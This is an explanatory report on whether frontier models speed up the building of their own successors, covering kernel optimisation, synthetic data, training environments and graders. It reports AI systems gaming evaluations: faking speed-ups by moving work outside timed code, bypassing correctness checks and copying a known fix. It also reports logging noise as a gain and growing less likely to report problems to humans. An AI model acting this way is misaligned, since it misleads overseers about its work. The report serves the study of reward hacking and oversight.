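# AI research automated by unreleased frontier models, and whether its gains compound out of public view

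## The claim and the links it depends on

AI research automation is the use of AI models to write code, prepare data, run experiments and check results in order to build better AI models. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do this with their own frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Their staff often start using a new model before the public can, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on the findings of an expert workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025.

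A stronger claim about this practice is that each model speeds up work on its successor, which is more capable and so speeds up the following round by more. The claim also holds that most of this happens with models that nobody outside the company has used. If that is true of a given developer, its public products are a poor guide to how capable its unreleased models are, and they become a worse guide every year.

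The mathematician I. J. Good sketched the idea in 1959, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, and gave it its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" follow an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes the passage with this condition.

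"Unquestionably" is too strong. Good gave a reason to think the machine could design a better one, but no reason to think the improvement would be large or that the next would come sooner. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing premise, which he called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham's 2026 survey of the field's vocabulary, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Without a premise like this, the improvements in Good's series can shrink until they hardly matter.

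Good was writing about a machine nobody had built. In April 2025 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, applied the argument to existing companies. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, describe a loop that starts modestly, with a company's own model helping its human researchers. Their joint work produces a more capable model, which the company puts to work as a better automated researcher, and the cycle repeats with people doing less each time. The setting for all this is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that developed it, whether or not the public can use it. (Stix and colleagues reserve the term for models that only the developer can use.)

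Stix and colleagues argue that outsiders could miss the gains because they could come almost entirely from better software, without the large hardware purchases that have so far alerted outsiders. Outsiders also cannot test a model that has no public product. The scenario is an argument about what could happen, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that little public information exists about what companies do internally. Senior people at the companies have since considered the scenario, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

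### How developers make a frontier model

In pretraining, the first stage, a neural network processes an enormous body of text and code, and its internal numbers, called weights, are adjusted so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. In reinforcement learning, the model then makes many attempts at tasks in simulated settings called training environments, such as a software project with a bug in it. A grader (a program or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. During evaluation, staff measure what the model can do and whether it behaves as intended. To release the model, the company adds safeguards and makes it available to customers. A company can use a model internally well before releasing it, or without ever releasing it.

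Research labour goes into deciding what a big training run should be and building what it needs. Once the run is under way, the work is mostly computation. Toner and colleagues divide the research labour between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code for the experiments, watch them for crashes, fix bugs, find efficiency gains, build training environments and assemble datasets. The two jobs overlap in practice, but the division matters because Toner and colleagues see models providing the most value in coding and other engineering tasks.

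Nearly all of this happens outside the final training run. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. The other 90 per cent was experimental compute, the computing power a developer uses to try out ideas. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball describes the daily work as a grind for minor gains in architecture, data and tooling that add up over a year. Researchers track the total as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. A method that reaches the same capability with half the compute doubles algorithmic efficiency.

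### A one-off gain and a compounding one

In this example with invented figures, a developer's staff and computing power never change. Without AI's help, its people need 12 months of research to produce each new model, and each model improves on the last by the same proportion. The entries show the months of waiting for each new model when AI helps in three different ways.

| | First model | Second model | Third model | Total |
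|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off gain: research runs 1.5 times faster throughout | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Compounding gain: each model multiplies research speed by a further 1.5 | 8 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 16.9 |
| Compounding gain, but each model takes twice as much research as the last | 8 | 10.7 | 14.2 | 32.9 |

A one-off gain shortens every wait by the same amount and then leaves the timetable alone. With a compounding gain the waits keep shrinking, and by the tenth model the developer would need about six days. The bottom row has exactly the same compounding help from AI, yet progress slows, because the problems get harder faster than the researchers get quicker. AI is still enormously useful there: without it the three models would have taken 84 months. (If each model took 1.5 times as much research as the last, the two effects would cancel and every wait would be 8 months.)

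After one model, nobody could tell these three developers apart, because all of them have gone from 12 months to 8. To distinguish them, an observer needs to see several generations or have an independent way to measure how much harder the problems are getting.

Apollo's worked example does not include compounding. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year and suppose that an AI system raises this to a ninefold gain. Since nine is three times three, the company would make what was previously a year's progress in six months. The calculation then holds this doubled pace constant. Stix and colleagues expect later models to bring further jumps but do not quantify them.

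### Three meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

People usually call this loop recursive self-improvement, but they mean different things by it. Researchers at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, found that some writers use the term for any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models, some only for full autonomy, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

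Contributing to its own improvement is a very low bar for a technology. Cunningham and colleagues point out that almost any technology does so, and AI has for a long time. Much of the research now published under "self" labels also has modest aims. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes bounded self-refinement, which converges and is already industrial practice, from the open-ended kind.

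Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, adopts the full-automation meaning, in which a system can design and develop its own successor with no human help. Clark has since distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity speeds up and the speed-up compounds. One can happen without the other, which is presumably why he wanted both words.

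Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps speeding up even if staff, compute and other outside inputs stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask about this rather than "recursive self-improvement", which they avoid as a technical term. They distinguish self-sustaining acceleration from an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities going to infinity in finite time.

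Full automation does not have to bring self-sustaining acceleration, though Good assumed it would. The arithmetic in the bottom row of the table stays the same even with no humans in the company, because automated researchers also face problems that get harder and have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues give these two reasons, diminishing returns and bottlenecks, for rejecting Good's "unquestionably".

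A further reason concerns the meaning of "full". The AI analyst Ajeya Cotra, whom Cunningham quotes, uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can just barely keep a sector producing without people. She uses "supremacy" for the later point at which removing the people would raise productivity. A company that fully automated its research at the point of adequacy would work more slowly than if it had kept its human researchers.

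A company's progress could also accelerate on its own with a fixed human staff, if the models made those people productive enough. Human involvement therefore doesn't rule out such an acceleration.

### Four links

For a real developer, the claim breaks into four statements that need different evidence:

1. Its models do real research work.
2. That work speeds up progress.
3. The faster progress feeds back strongly enough to sustain itself.
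4. The gains stay private.

Companies like to publish the share of their code that AI writes, but that share can be high even when the models do little of the research. If people still choose every experiment and rewrite the few lines that matter, the models are mainly saving them typing. Better models might speed up such a company a great deal, but it would not have them yet.

Real work by AI can also fail to speed up research. Toner and colleagues apply Amdahl's law from computer science, under which the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much the whole can speed up. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project finishes at most twice as fast. Ball's essay gives a wide range of possible gains for a hypothetical company with 1,000 research and engineering staff that adds vastly more automated ones. If efficiency gains scale with the number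 of researchers, ten times as many researchers would bring ten times the annual gain, which Ball thinks unlikely. If people had already found most of what was practical to find, the gain might only double, or rise by a fifth.

Two measures of AI capability are commonly used to judge whether progress has sped up. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Plotting the best score at each date shows whether frontier models are improving faster than before. METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Cunningham and colleagues consider both measures flawed.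 Neither measure alone can show what caused a speed-up, because a developer's scores will also climb faster if it buys more chips.

The claim also depends on how strongly each improvement feeds back into further improvement. Even if models speed up research considerably, the effect may level off, as in the variant that Toner and colleagues call "fizzle". The formal test of this feedback is whether a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1 per cent.

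A recent finding about Anthropic shows how easily people confuse speed with feedback. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks going through the company's internal data. METR's best guess was that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that its own AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, which Ball wrote after joining OpenAI, relays the sceptics' reply that spending on compute has been growing faster still. If METR is right on both counts, that would be good evidence that models speed up research on well-specified tasks, the kind METR's estimate covers. It would not settle whether there is feedback, because a trend line that steepens once fits the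 top row of the table as well as the middle one.

Privacy is a separate question with two parts: whether outsiders know about the gains, and whether competitors get them. A company could accelerate its research in full view by releasing each model as soon as it was ready. Rivals could then use the model for their own research, or train on its outputs to acquire some of its abilities (distillation). Departing staff can also carry methods to a competitor without the public knowing. And a company may withhold a model for commercial reasons even if the model speeds up research very little. Toner and colleagues describe a major strategic surprise in which research accelerates enormously inside a company, with few visible effects until its systems start operating outside. That outcome requires all four statements to be true of the same developer at the same time.

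## Tracing the successor's training code and kernels

Software is the easiest place to check whether a developer's models do real research work, because code changes leave a record and anyone with access can time the program before and after. The software behind a training run has several layers. Training scripts define the neural network and feed it data. They run on a cluster of thousands of connected chips, where a scheduler assigns jobs to machines. Kernels, the lowest layer, are small programs that each carry out one mathematical operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices (large grids of numbers). A training run calls the same kernels repeatedly, so a faster kernel shortens the whole run.

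An investigator tracing a model's contribution to its successor has to find out what the model changed, whether the developer used that change to train the successor, and how much of the training run depends on it. The investigator can't learn any of this from the share of the company's code that AI writes.

*KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system at Meta whose AI agents write kernels for several kinds of chip. The system cut development time from weeks to hours, and Meta uses the kernels in production. They train and serve recommendation models, including those behind Meta's advertising, so the savings don't lower the cost of building a successor to the language model that wrote the kernels.

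### How a model speeds up a program

Published systems for this work share a cycle:

1. People supply a working program, mark the parts that the model may rewrite, and write an evaluator, which is a script that scores new versions.
2. The model reads the program along with some earlier attempts and proposes a new version.
3. The evaluator compiles the new version and runs it, ideally on the chip that will run it in practice.
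4. The evaluator times the run and checks the results against those of the original program. A version that gets them wrong is out, however fast it is.
5. The version and its score go into an archive, which supplies the examples for the next attempt.

In *Kernel-Smith* (2026), a system for writing kernels, the archive supplies the model with some of the best kernels so far and some that differ from them, which makes it less likely to spend the whole search refining one idea. Searches of this kind can be long. The payments company Klarna went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks, according to Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*.

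People still do much of the work. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) gives an unusually clear account of how people and agents divided the work in a kernel-writing contest. The human team chose to minimise the average running time over all the contest's input sizes, built the testing setup and told the agents where to look for reference code. When progress stalled, the team switched between GPT and Claude models or had several agents debate the problem. The agents wrote the candidate kernels, read the timing data and suggested what to try next.

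Kernels suit this cycle because a machine can check them quickly and with little compute. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops*, a survey by Chen, Wang and Qu, found that AI systems improve themselves most where the check on the result is most reliable. Code that a computer can run and time is among the easiest results to check reliably. The choice of which research problem to work on is the hardest to check, so success with kernels is weak evidence that a model could make that choice well.

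### AlphaEvolve and Gemini

One of the clearest published examples of a model contributing to its own training comes from Google DeepMind. Its coding agent, AlphaEvolve, runs the cycle above, with Gemini models proposing the changes. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve* how they applied it to a matrix multiplication kernel that Google uses to train Gemini.

The matrices in a training run are too big for a chip to multiply in one go, so the kernel cuts them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and what the surrounding code is doing. Engineers had written a rule for choosing the size, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better one, timing each candidate on real chips. It could change only how the kernel divided the work, not the mathematics, so a bad candidate could slow the kernel but not make its results wrong. The researchers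 collected matrix shapes from people who used the kernel, had AlphaEvolve optimise the rule on half of them, and tested it on the other half to check that it worked on shapes it hadn't been tuned for.

The new rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average than the engineers' rule had, and cut Gemini's overall training time by 1 per cent. Google put it into production. The search took days, whereas kernel engineers had needed several months. The trace is complete because Gemini proposed the rule, and the kernel that uses it trains Gemini.

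The other results in the same paper are harder to connect to a successor. AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the computing resources across Google's data centres, which do much more than train Gemini. It sped up an attention kernel (attention is the core operation of today's language models) by 32 per cent, but in a model that Google was serving to users, not training. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in an upcoming Google chip. The chip's designers confirmed that the change was correct, but standard design tools independently found the same improvement later in the process, so Google would have had it without AlphaEvolve.

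Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published a year later, reports that the company regularly uses the agent in designing its next generation of AI chips, and that one unusual circuit design has gone into the silicon. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast memory), a job that had previously taken people months. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, and Google Cloud still quotes the original 23 per cent and 1 per cent in its marketing. Klarna claims to have doubled the training throughput of one of its largest models with AlphaEvolve, but that is a customer testimonial in a product announcement, and it doesn't show how well Klarna had tuned the model before.

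### Why 23 per cent became 1 per cent

Amdahl's law also applies inside a training run: speeding up a kernel saves time only while that kernel is running.

Novikov and colleagues don't give the kernel's share of the Gemini run's time, but it can be estimated from their two percentages. A kernel that is 1.23 times as fast takes 19 per cent less time. If that saving shortens the whole run by 1 per cent, the kernel must account for about 5.3 per cent of the run. In a 100-day run, the kernel's time would fall from 5.3 days to 4.3, and the run would finish in 99 days.

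Cutting one kernel's running time to zero would save only 5.3 days. Making ten kernels of the same size 23 per cent faster would save about 10 days in total. The gains add up, but a developer has to find them in many places, and its engineers have already had the most reason to look at the kernels that take the most time.

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Stix and colleagues assume, it rises by 1 per cent in a little over three days. The 1 per cent saving in Gemini's training was therefore worth about three days of ordinary progress. This comparison only works if compute means chip time, because a faster kernel doesn't reduce the number of operations in a training run. The months of engineering time that AlphaEvolve freed may well have been worth more to Google than the 1 per cent, provided the engineers used that time productively.

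Novikov and colleagues call the gains from this feedback moderate and say that an improvement takes months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve.

### From 3x to 52x on a small model

Much larger numbers come from a test Anthropic has given to successive models. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speed-up of about 3x for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52x for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the report of test results that accompanied the model, gives two scores in between.

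| | Speed-up | Share of original running time left |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | about 3x | 33% |
| Skilled human, after 4 to 8 hours | 4x | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5x | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34x | 2.9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 52x | 1.9% |

The right-hand column, calculated from the left, makes the recent progress look less dramatic. Opus 4 had already removed two thirds of the original running time, and going from 34x to 52x removed one more percentage point of it. That last step would still allow about 50% more runs in a day, so both columns are accurate, but a multiple makes it easy to overlook how little time is left to save.

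Anthropic warns against reading the 52x result as a real-world training speed-up. The size of the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Given time, a good engineer will also get a large multiple from a wasteful program. In a separate kernel-writing task, Anthropic equates a 200x speed-up with eight hours of human work and 300x with 40 hours. Mythos Preview's best score on that task was 399x, which isn't comparable to the 52x result because the starting code was different.

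The test does support comparing models on the same starting code. In eleven months, Claude went from slightly below what a skilled person achieves in four to eight hours to far above it, though that human figure isn't the most a person could achieve. Small changes in the set-up can matter too. On the kernel task, Opus 4.6 scored 190x, which was worse than the older Opus 4.5, and then 427x with an experimental scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts.

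The series is also no longer useful as a safety measure. Recent models beat the best human scores on so many of these automated tasks that Anthropic did not run the tasks on Claude Mythos 5.1, whose system card dates from September 2026. METR tested that model on a budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model the fastest, and found it markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained the model specifically for such tasks. Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level on the tests that needed the most judgement and open-ended reasoning.

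### Debugging the run

Besides making code faster, models can help find out why training runs crash, a task that can hold up a whole team. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a short description of the problem. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, in about two hours. Anthropic estimates the same work would take a person two to three days.

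A fix like this leaves no trace in the successor. If the crashed jobs were part of the successor's development, the successor arrives sooner, and the only evidence is in incident logs. Anthropic now uses such records in a test called CoBench, which gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from the time of a real problem and compares the model's diagnosis with the cause that the engineers eventually found. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85 per cent. Mythos 5.1 scores below that, and slightly below the older Opus 5.

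OpenAI made the boldest public claim of this kind on 5 February 2026, when it called GPT‑5.3‑Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) says that OpenAI staff used early versions of the model to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Some of the detailed examples credit GPT‑5.3‑Codex, but others credit "Codex", OpenAI's coding product, which had also run on earlier models, so those examples may not all describe the new model's work.

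| What it did | OpenAI credits | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored and debugged the training run, and tracked patterns in it | Codex | Training |
| Analysed the quality of interactions, proposed fixes and built tools for comparing the model's behaviour with earlier models | Codex | Training and testing |
| Adapted the software around the model, and found bugs behind odd cases that users met | Codex | Deployment |
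| Wrote simple text classifiers to measure progress and user reactions in session logs | GPT‑5.3‑Codex | Testing |
| Built data pipelines and charts with a data scientist | GPT‑5.3‑Codex | Testing |
| Added and removed chips as user traffic changed | GPT‑5.3‑Codex | Launch |

The jobs that OpenAI credits to GPT‑5.3‑Codex by name all come after the main training work. Its general statement about early versions goes further, describing an unfinished version that helped train a later version of the same model. This is useful engineering work, and some of it probably shortened the schedule, but OpenAI gives no figure for the speedup, and nothing on the list is a new training method or network design. "Instrumental" is a defensible word for debugging a training run, but "creating itself" suggests much more than the examples support.

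Staff can overestimate such contributions in good faith. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview internally, people at Anthropic claimed several times that the model had independently delivered a major piece of research. The company followed up each claim and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than people had first thought or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. An outsider who has only the first enthusiastic report can't make that correction.

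### False speed-ups

When a search rewards speed, any gap in the correctness check is a possible shortcut. The best-known failure involved the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that writes kernels for Nvidia chips. The Japanese company Sakana AI announced it in February 2025 and claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over standard code. Outside programmers tried the kernels and found that some of the advertised gains were not real. Sakana AI then acknowledged that its system had used a memory exploit in the evaluation code to bypass the correctness check in a number of cases. A kernel that does no work and returns whatever is already in memory can look very fast, and it will pass the check if the right answer is still there.

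The problem persists in better models. In Anthropic's small-model test, Mythos Preview found that the evaluator called one function outside the timed part of the program. It moved all the relevant computation into that function, so the timed part only had to look up the answer. This gave a correct answer but a fake speed-up. Anthropic had not seen an earlier model do this in these tests. Its automatic checks flag such attempts, the company excluded the affected runs, and people reviewed the top-scoring runs by hand, so the 52x should not contain this trick.

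A model can also report misleading results without tampering with the evaluator. After finishing one optimisation job, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. In its notes, it put the stable running time at about 7.58 microseconds but recorded a run of 7.473 as the new best, a 1.4 per cent gain that doesn't exist. Kernel work requires adding up dozens of small improvements, so an engineer could end up with a respectable total that is partly noise.

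Developers can guard against misleading results by testing on inputs that the model has not seen, as Google did with its matrix shapes, and by reporting the median of many timed runs. For the attention kernel, Google checked each candidate on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs, because a program can pass every random test and still fail on a rare case. The most convincing evidence is a measurement after deployment. Google first measured the 0.7 per cent gain from AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule in a simulator and later confirmed it on its actual machines.

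A company can make a real speed-up look more impressive by choosing a weak baseline. *KernelShift* (November 2026), a benchmark, compares AI-written kernels for ordinary processors with several kinds of existing code. The speed-ups ranged from 2.4x to 19.8x across four code libraries when measured against the plain compiled code that the agents started from. The best results were between 1.56x and 2.74x against hand-written code in widely used open-source libraries. The best agent averaged 0.70x against kernels that a vendor had specially tuned, so its kernels were slower on average, although they were faster on two of the six.

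### The hardware ceiling

A chip can perform only so many operations and move only so much data per second, and one of these limits sets each kernel's fastest possible running time. The maximum speed-up is 1 divided by the fraction of that limit the kernel already reaches. A kernel at 50 per cent of its limit can at most double in speed, and one at 80 per cent can get at most 1.25 times faster.

This helps explain the 52x speedup. If the program performs the same operations as before, code that becomes 52 times faster must have started at less than 2 per cent of the speed the hardware allowed. Nobody trains a frontier model on code that slow, because it would be too expensive. AlphaEvolve's gains were 23 and 32 per cent on code that Google's experts had already tuned.

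The ceiling also applies to the whole run. Suppose, with invented figures, that kernels take up 80 per cent of a training run's time and each runs at half its hardware limit. If a model brought them all up to that limit, the kernels would take half the time and the run would take 60 per cent as long, a 1.67-fold speedup that could happen only once.

Successive models would also have to share that gain. If the first model raised the kernels from 50 to 75 per cent of the limit, they would run 1.5 times as fast. The second model, even if it were far more capable, could then speed them up by at most 1.33 times. Faster kernels might temporarily speed up a developer's growth, but with the chips and the mathematics unchanged, they can't supply the compounding gain that the claim about successors depends on.

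The chip and the algorithm can both change. A new chip has a new limit, and kernels tuned for the old one may run badly on it, so each new chip requires more work. Here, saving engineering time is probably worth more than the last few per cent of speed, because a developer that gets good kernels in days can start using its new chips months earlier. A better algorithm also moves the limit, by reaching the same result with fewer operations. To find one, a model has to propose changes to the training method itself. Timing the code is no longer enough to test these changes, and the developer may need expensive experiments to learn whether a change that helps a small model also helps a large one.

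## Tracing the successor's data, training environments and graders

A model can help decide what its successor learns, as well as write faster kernels, which only make training cheaper. It can write text for pretraining or pick out the text worth keeping. For reinforcement learning, it can build the tasks, write the tests that define success and score the attempts.

Good tasks may be the scarcest of these ingredients. *AutoGym* (2026), which describes a system for generating tasks, starts from the view that training environments now limit AI agents more than the learning algorithm does. Environments are expensive to build, and a fixed set becomes less useful as its contents leak into training data.

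### What developers disclose

Anthropic acknowledges using models that the public can't access to help train the ones it sells. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports a training corpus of more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. Some of the text is synthetic (generated by a model), and some of that synthetic data came from Anthropic models "not available on the market". The company says it may also train on data from its employees' use of internal-only model versions.

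This is direct evidence for the route, but it doesn't show how much the route matters. A model that isn't on the market could be the company's most advanced one, a retired one, or a small one that sorts documents. Anthropic doesn't say what share of the data is synthetic. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, points out that the company doesn't list the models that generated the data. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for another model, *Claude Fable 5*, gives even less detail, mentioning only "synthetic data generated by other models" and some filtering.

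Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, count generating training data as a privileged use of a model, alongside AI research. They want developers to disclose this use and to say whether their internal models belong to the same family as their public ones. Model family matters because it affects one way in which faults can spread.

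### One coding task, from specification to reward

The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi has published a much fuller account. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes the reinforcement learning of two models, with coding making up 68 per cent of the tasks. One of its examples is an old bug in pytest, a popular tool for testing Python programs, which stopped some files from loading on Windows. Tasks of this kind go through roughly these steps:

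1. **Specification.** Xiaomi collects the bug report and the reference patch, which is the change that fixed the bug. If the report is too vague, a language model writes a new one from the patch, with instructions not to give away the solution.
2. **Environment.** The model in training gets the project's code as it was before the fix. Xiaomi deletes later versions, logs and stored files that could contain the answer, and restricts network access.
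3. **Tests.** Some tests must fail before the reference patch and pass after it. Others must pass both times, which protects features that already worked. The results must stay the same over eight reruns.
4. **Audit.** A coding agent attempts the task four times. An auditing agent works out what a correct solution requires, judges the four attempts and compares its verdicts with the test results. If a wrong solution passed, the tests are probably incomplete. If a right one failed, they are probably too strict.
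5. **Attack.** A "hack agent" looks for ways to pass without solving the task. Xiaomi closed the gaps it found and ran it again, until it could no longer find any.
6. **Reward.** During training, the model makes 16 attempts. A pass earns 1 and a failure 0.

An attempt's contribution to training depends on how its reward compares with the group's average. If 4 of the 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. For most coding tasks, a grader model then reads all the attempts together. It resets the reward to zero for any that relied on a leaked answer, and shifts credit from clumsy passing solutions to better ones.

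Models do much of the work in this process, but Xiaomi rarely specifies which ones. It does say that an earlier version of MiMo-V2.6 scored the office work attempted by the version in training, which is a short loop within the development of a single model.

Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on this training for its larger model, including about $330,000 (12.7 per cent) on the graders. The model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. Xiaomi didn't train a second model on tasks built by people, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from using models to build the tasks.

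Xiaomi tested the grader separately, on its smaller model. Without the grader, attempts grew longer until more of them hit the length limit, and the pass rate stopped improving reliably. The model also increasingly hid errors, loosened checks and changed settings to suit the evaluation. With the grader, it tended to write smaller, more precise patches. The model apparently learned something from the grader that it couldn't learn from the tests, although this was one comparison and Xiaomi did its own assessment of the code.

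### Can a model teach more than it knows?

The case for strong compounding is that this route has no limit comparable to the one hardware sets on kernel speed. A more capable model could write harder tasks and notice subtler mistakes. Its successor would learn more as a result and could then prepare even better training material for the next model.

A model may not be able to write tasks that challenge a model as capable as itself. According to *AutoGym*, when a language model writes a task in one pass, convoluted wording can make the task look hard, but models of similar ability can often solve it. Many generated tasks are also broken. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that only 48.6 per cent of the tasks in raw web environments made by a language model could be carried out. An agent that fails an impossible task gets a low score because of the environment's error. Agents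 learned better from verified environments, but a single check by a language model still left many serious defects.

One way around the problem is to build tasks from existing human work. People found and fixed the pytest bug years ago, so a correct solution exists whether or not the model could have found it. Xiaomi also has agents pick out working functions in existing software and turn them into tasks. For security training, it uses tens of thousands of bugs that people confirmed in OSS-Fuzz, a public bug-finding project. Having a model convert human work into tasks can save a great deal of labour and lets a model train on problems beyond its present ability, but it depends on a stock of solved problems that the model did not create.

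A model can also keep adjusting tasks to suit the learner. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) uses a language model to make each already verified task harder, easier or different, aiming for the edge of what the learner can currently learn. This makes better use of the existing tasks. It is also the closest of these methods to the compounding loop, because each improvement in the learner changes which tasks it gets next. Every new version of a task still needs sound tests.

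### Checkable tasks and tasks of judgement

How far a model can replace human teachers depends on what its judgments can be checked against. Xiaomi's tasks range from those with strict checks to those that are matters of taste.

| Task | How Xiaomi scores it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known security bug | Code compares the type and location of the crash with a confirmed report | Covers only bugs that somebody has already confirmed |
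| Repair software | Tests decide what passes, and a model compares the passing solutions | Tests can miss a requirement or reject a valid solution |
| Complete professional work | Code checks figures and file formats, and a model judges the content | Several judges can agree and all be wrong |
| Design a website | A model applies basic standards and then compares the designs | No correct answer exists to compare with |

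For the security tasks, Xiaomi rejected language models as judges because their verdicts on the same solution varied between runs. Developers can make a judge's verdicts more consistent by giving it facts, so *Agent World Model* (2026), another system for building environments, supplies its judge with evidence from code checks.

A check that always gives the same result for the same attempt can still be wrong. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), a language model writes each task together with a program that decides whether an attempt passed. One task is to sort apartments by price and report the first on the list. If the model gets the task wrong when writing the program, the program will repeat that mistake every time it runs.

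A check can also work for years and then fail with a better agent. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a 2024 experiment in NetHack, a dungeon game, where the agent had to reach a character called the Oracle. Klissarov and colleagues had trained the agent with rewards based on a language model's assessment of its progress in the game. The environment's code checked whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent. The agent learned to take a drug that made it hallucinate, so the symbol appeared next to it when the Oracle wasn't there. Earlier algorithms tested in the same environment had never found this trick.

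Training can also affect behaviour that no grader scores. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of AI agents on 147 environments with a reward shared by the whole team. The agents still refused harmful actions, but in two of three test scenarios they became less likely to report problems to humans. The researchers suspect this happened because the training never rewarded reporting, though their experiments don't isolate the cause.

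The gains compound unevenly because models can do more to train a successor in coding than in choosing research directions. Chen and colleagues found that models that reward themselves tend to exploit their own judges. A more capable judge helps only if it gets better at judging faster than the learner gets better at exploiting it.

### How a faulty grader teaches cheating

Reward hacking is earning reward by exploiting the environment or the grader instead of doing the task as intended. In Xiaomi's pytest task, the model installed a newer release of pytest and read the fix in its code. The model's patch could then pass every test, although the model had not worked out the repair itself.

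Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's honest attempts succeed 20 per cent of the time. An exploit gets past the grader 90 per cent of the time but never solves the task. At first the model tries the exploit in 1 per cent of its attempts. After each round, training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to how often it passed. The ratio of exploits to honest attempts therefore grows by a factor of 4.5 (0.9 divided by 0.2) each round.

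| Round | Attempts that use the exploit | Attempts that pass | Attempts that solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 21% | 20% |
| 1 | 4% | 23% | 19% |
| 2 | 17% | 32% | 17% |
| 3 | 48% | 54% | 10% |
| 4 | 81% | 76% | 4% |
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 1% |

The developer sees the pass rate quadruple while the model almost stops solving the tasks. Real training is messier, and the exploit may spread faster or slower, but it will spread as long as it earns more reward than solving the tasks does.

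To reverse the trend, the developer has to bring the exploit's pass rate below 20 per cent, which means catching more than 78 per cent of the exploits that now get through. Catching half would only slow the spread, because an exploit that passes 45 per cent of the time still beats honest work.

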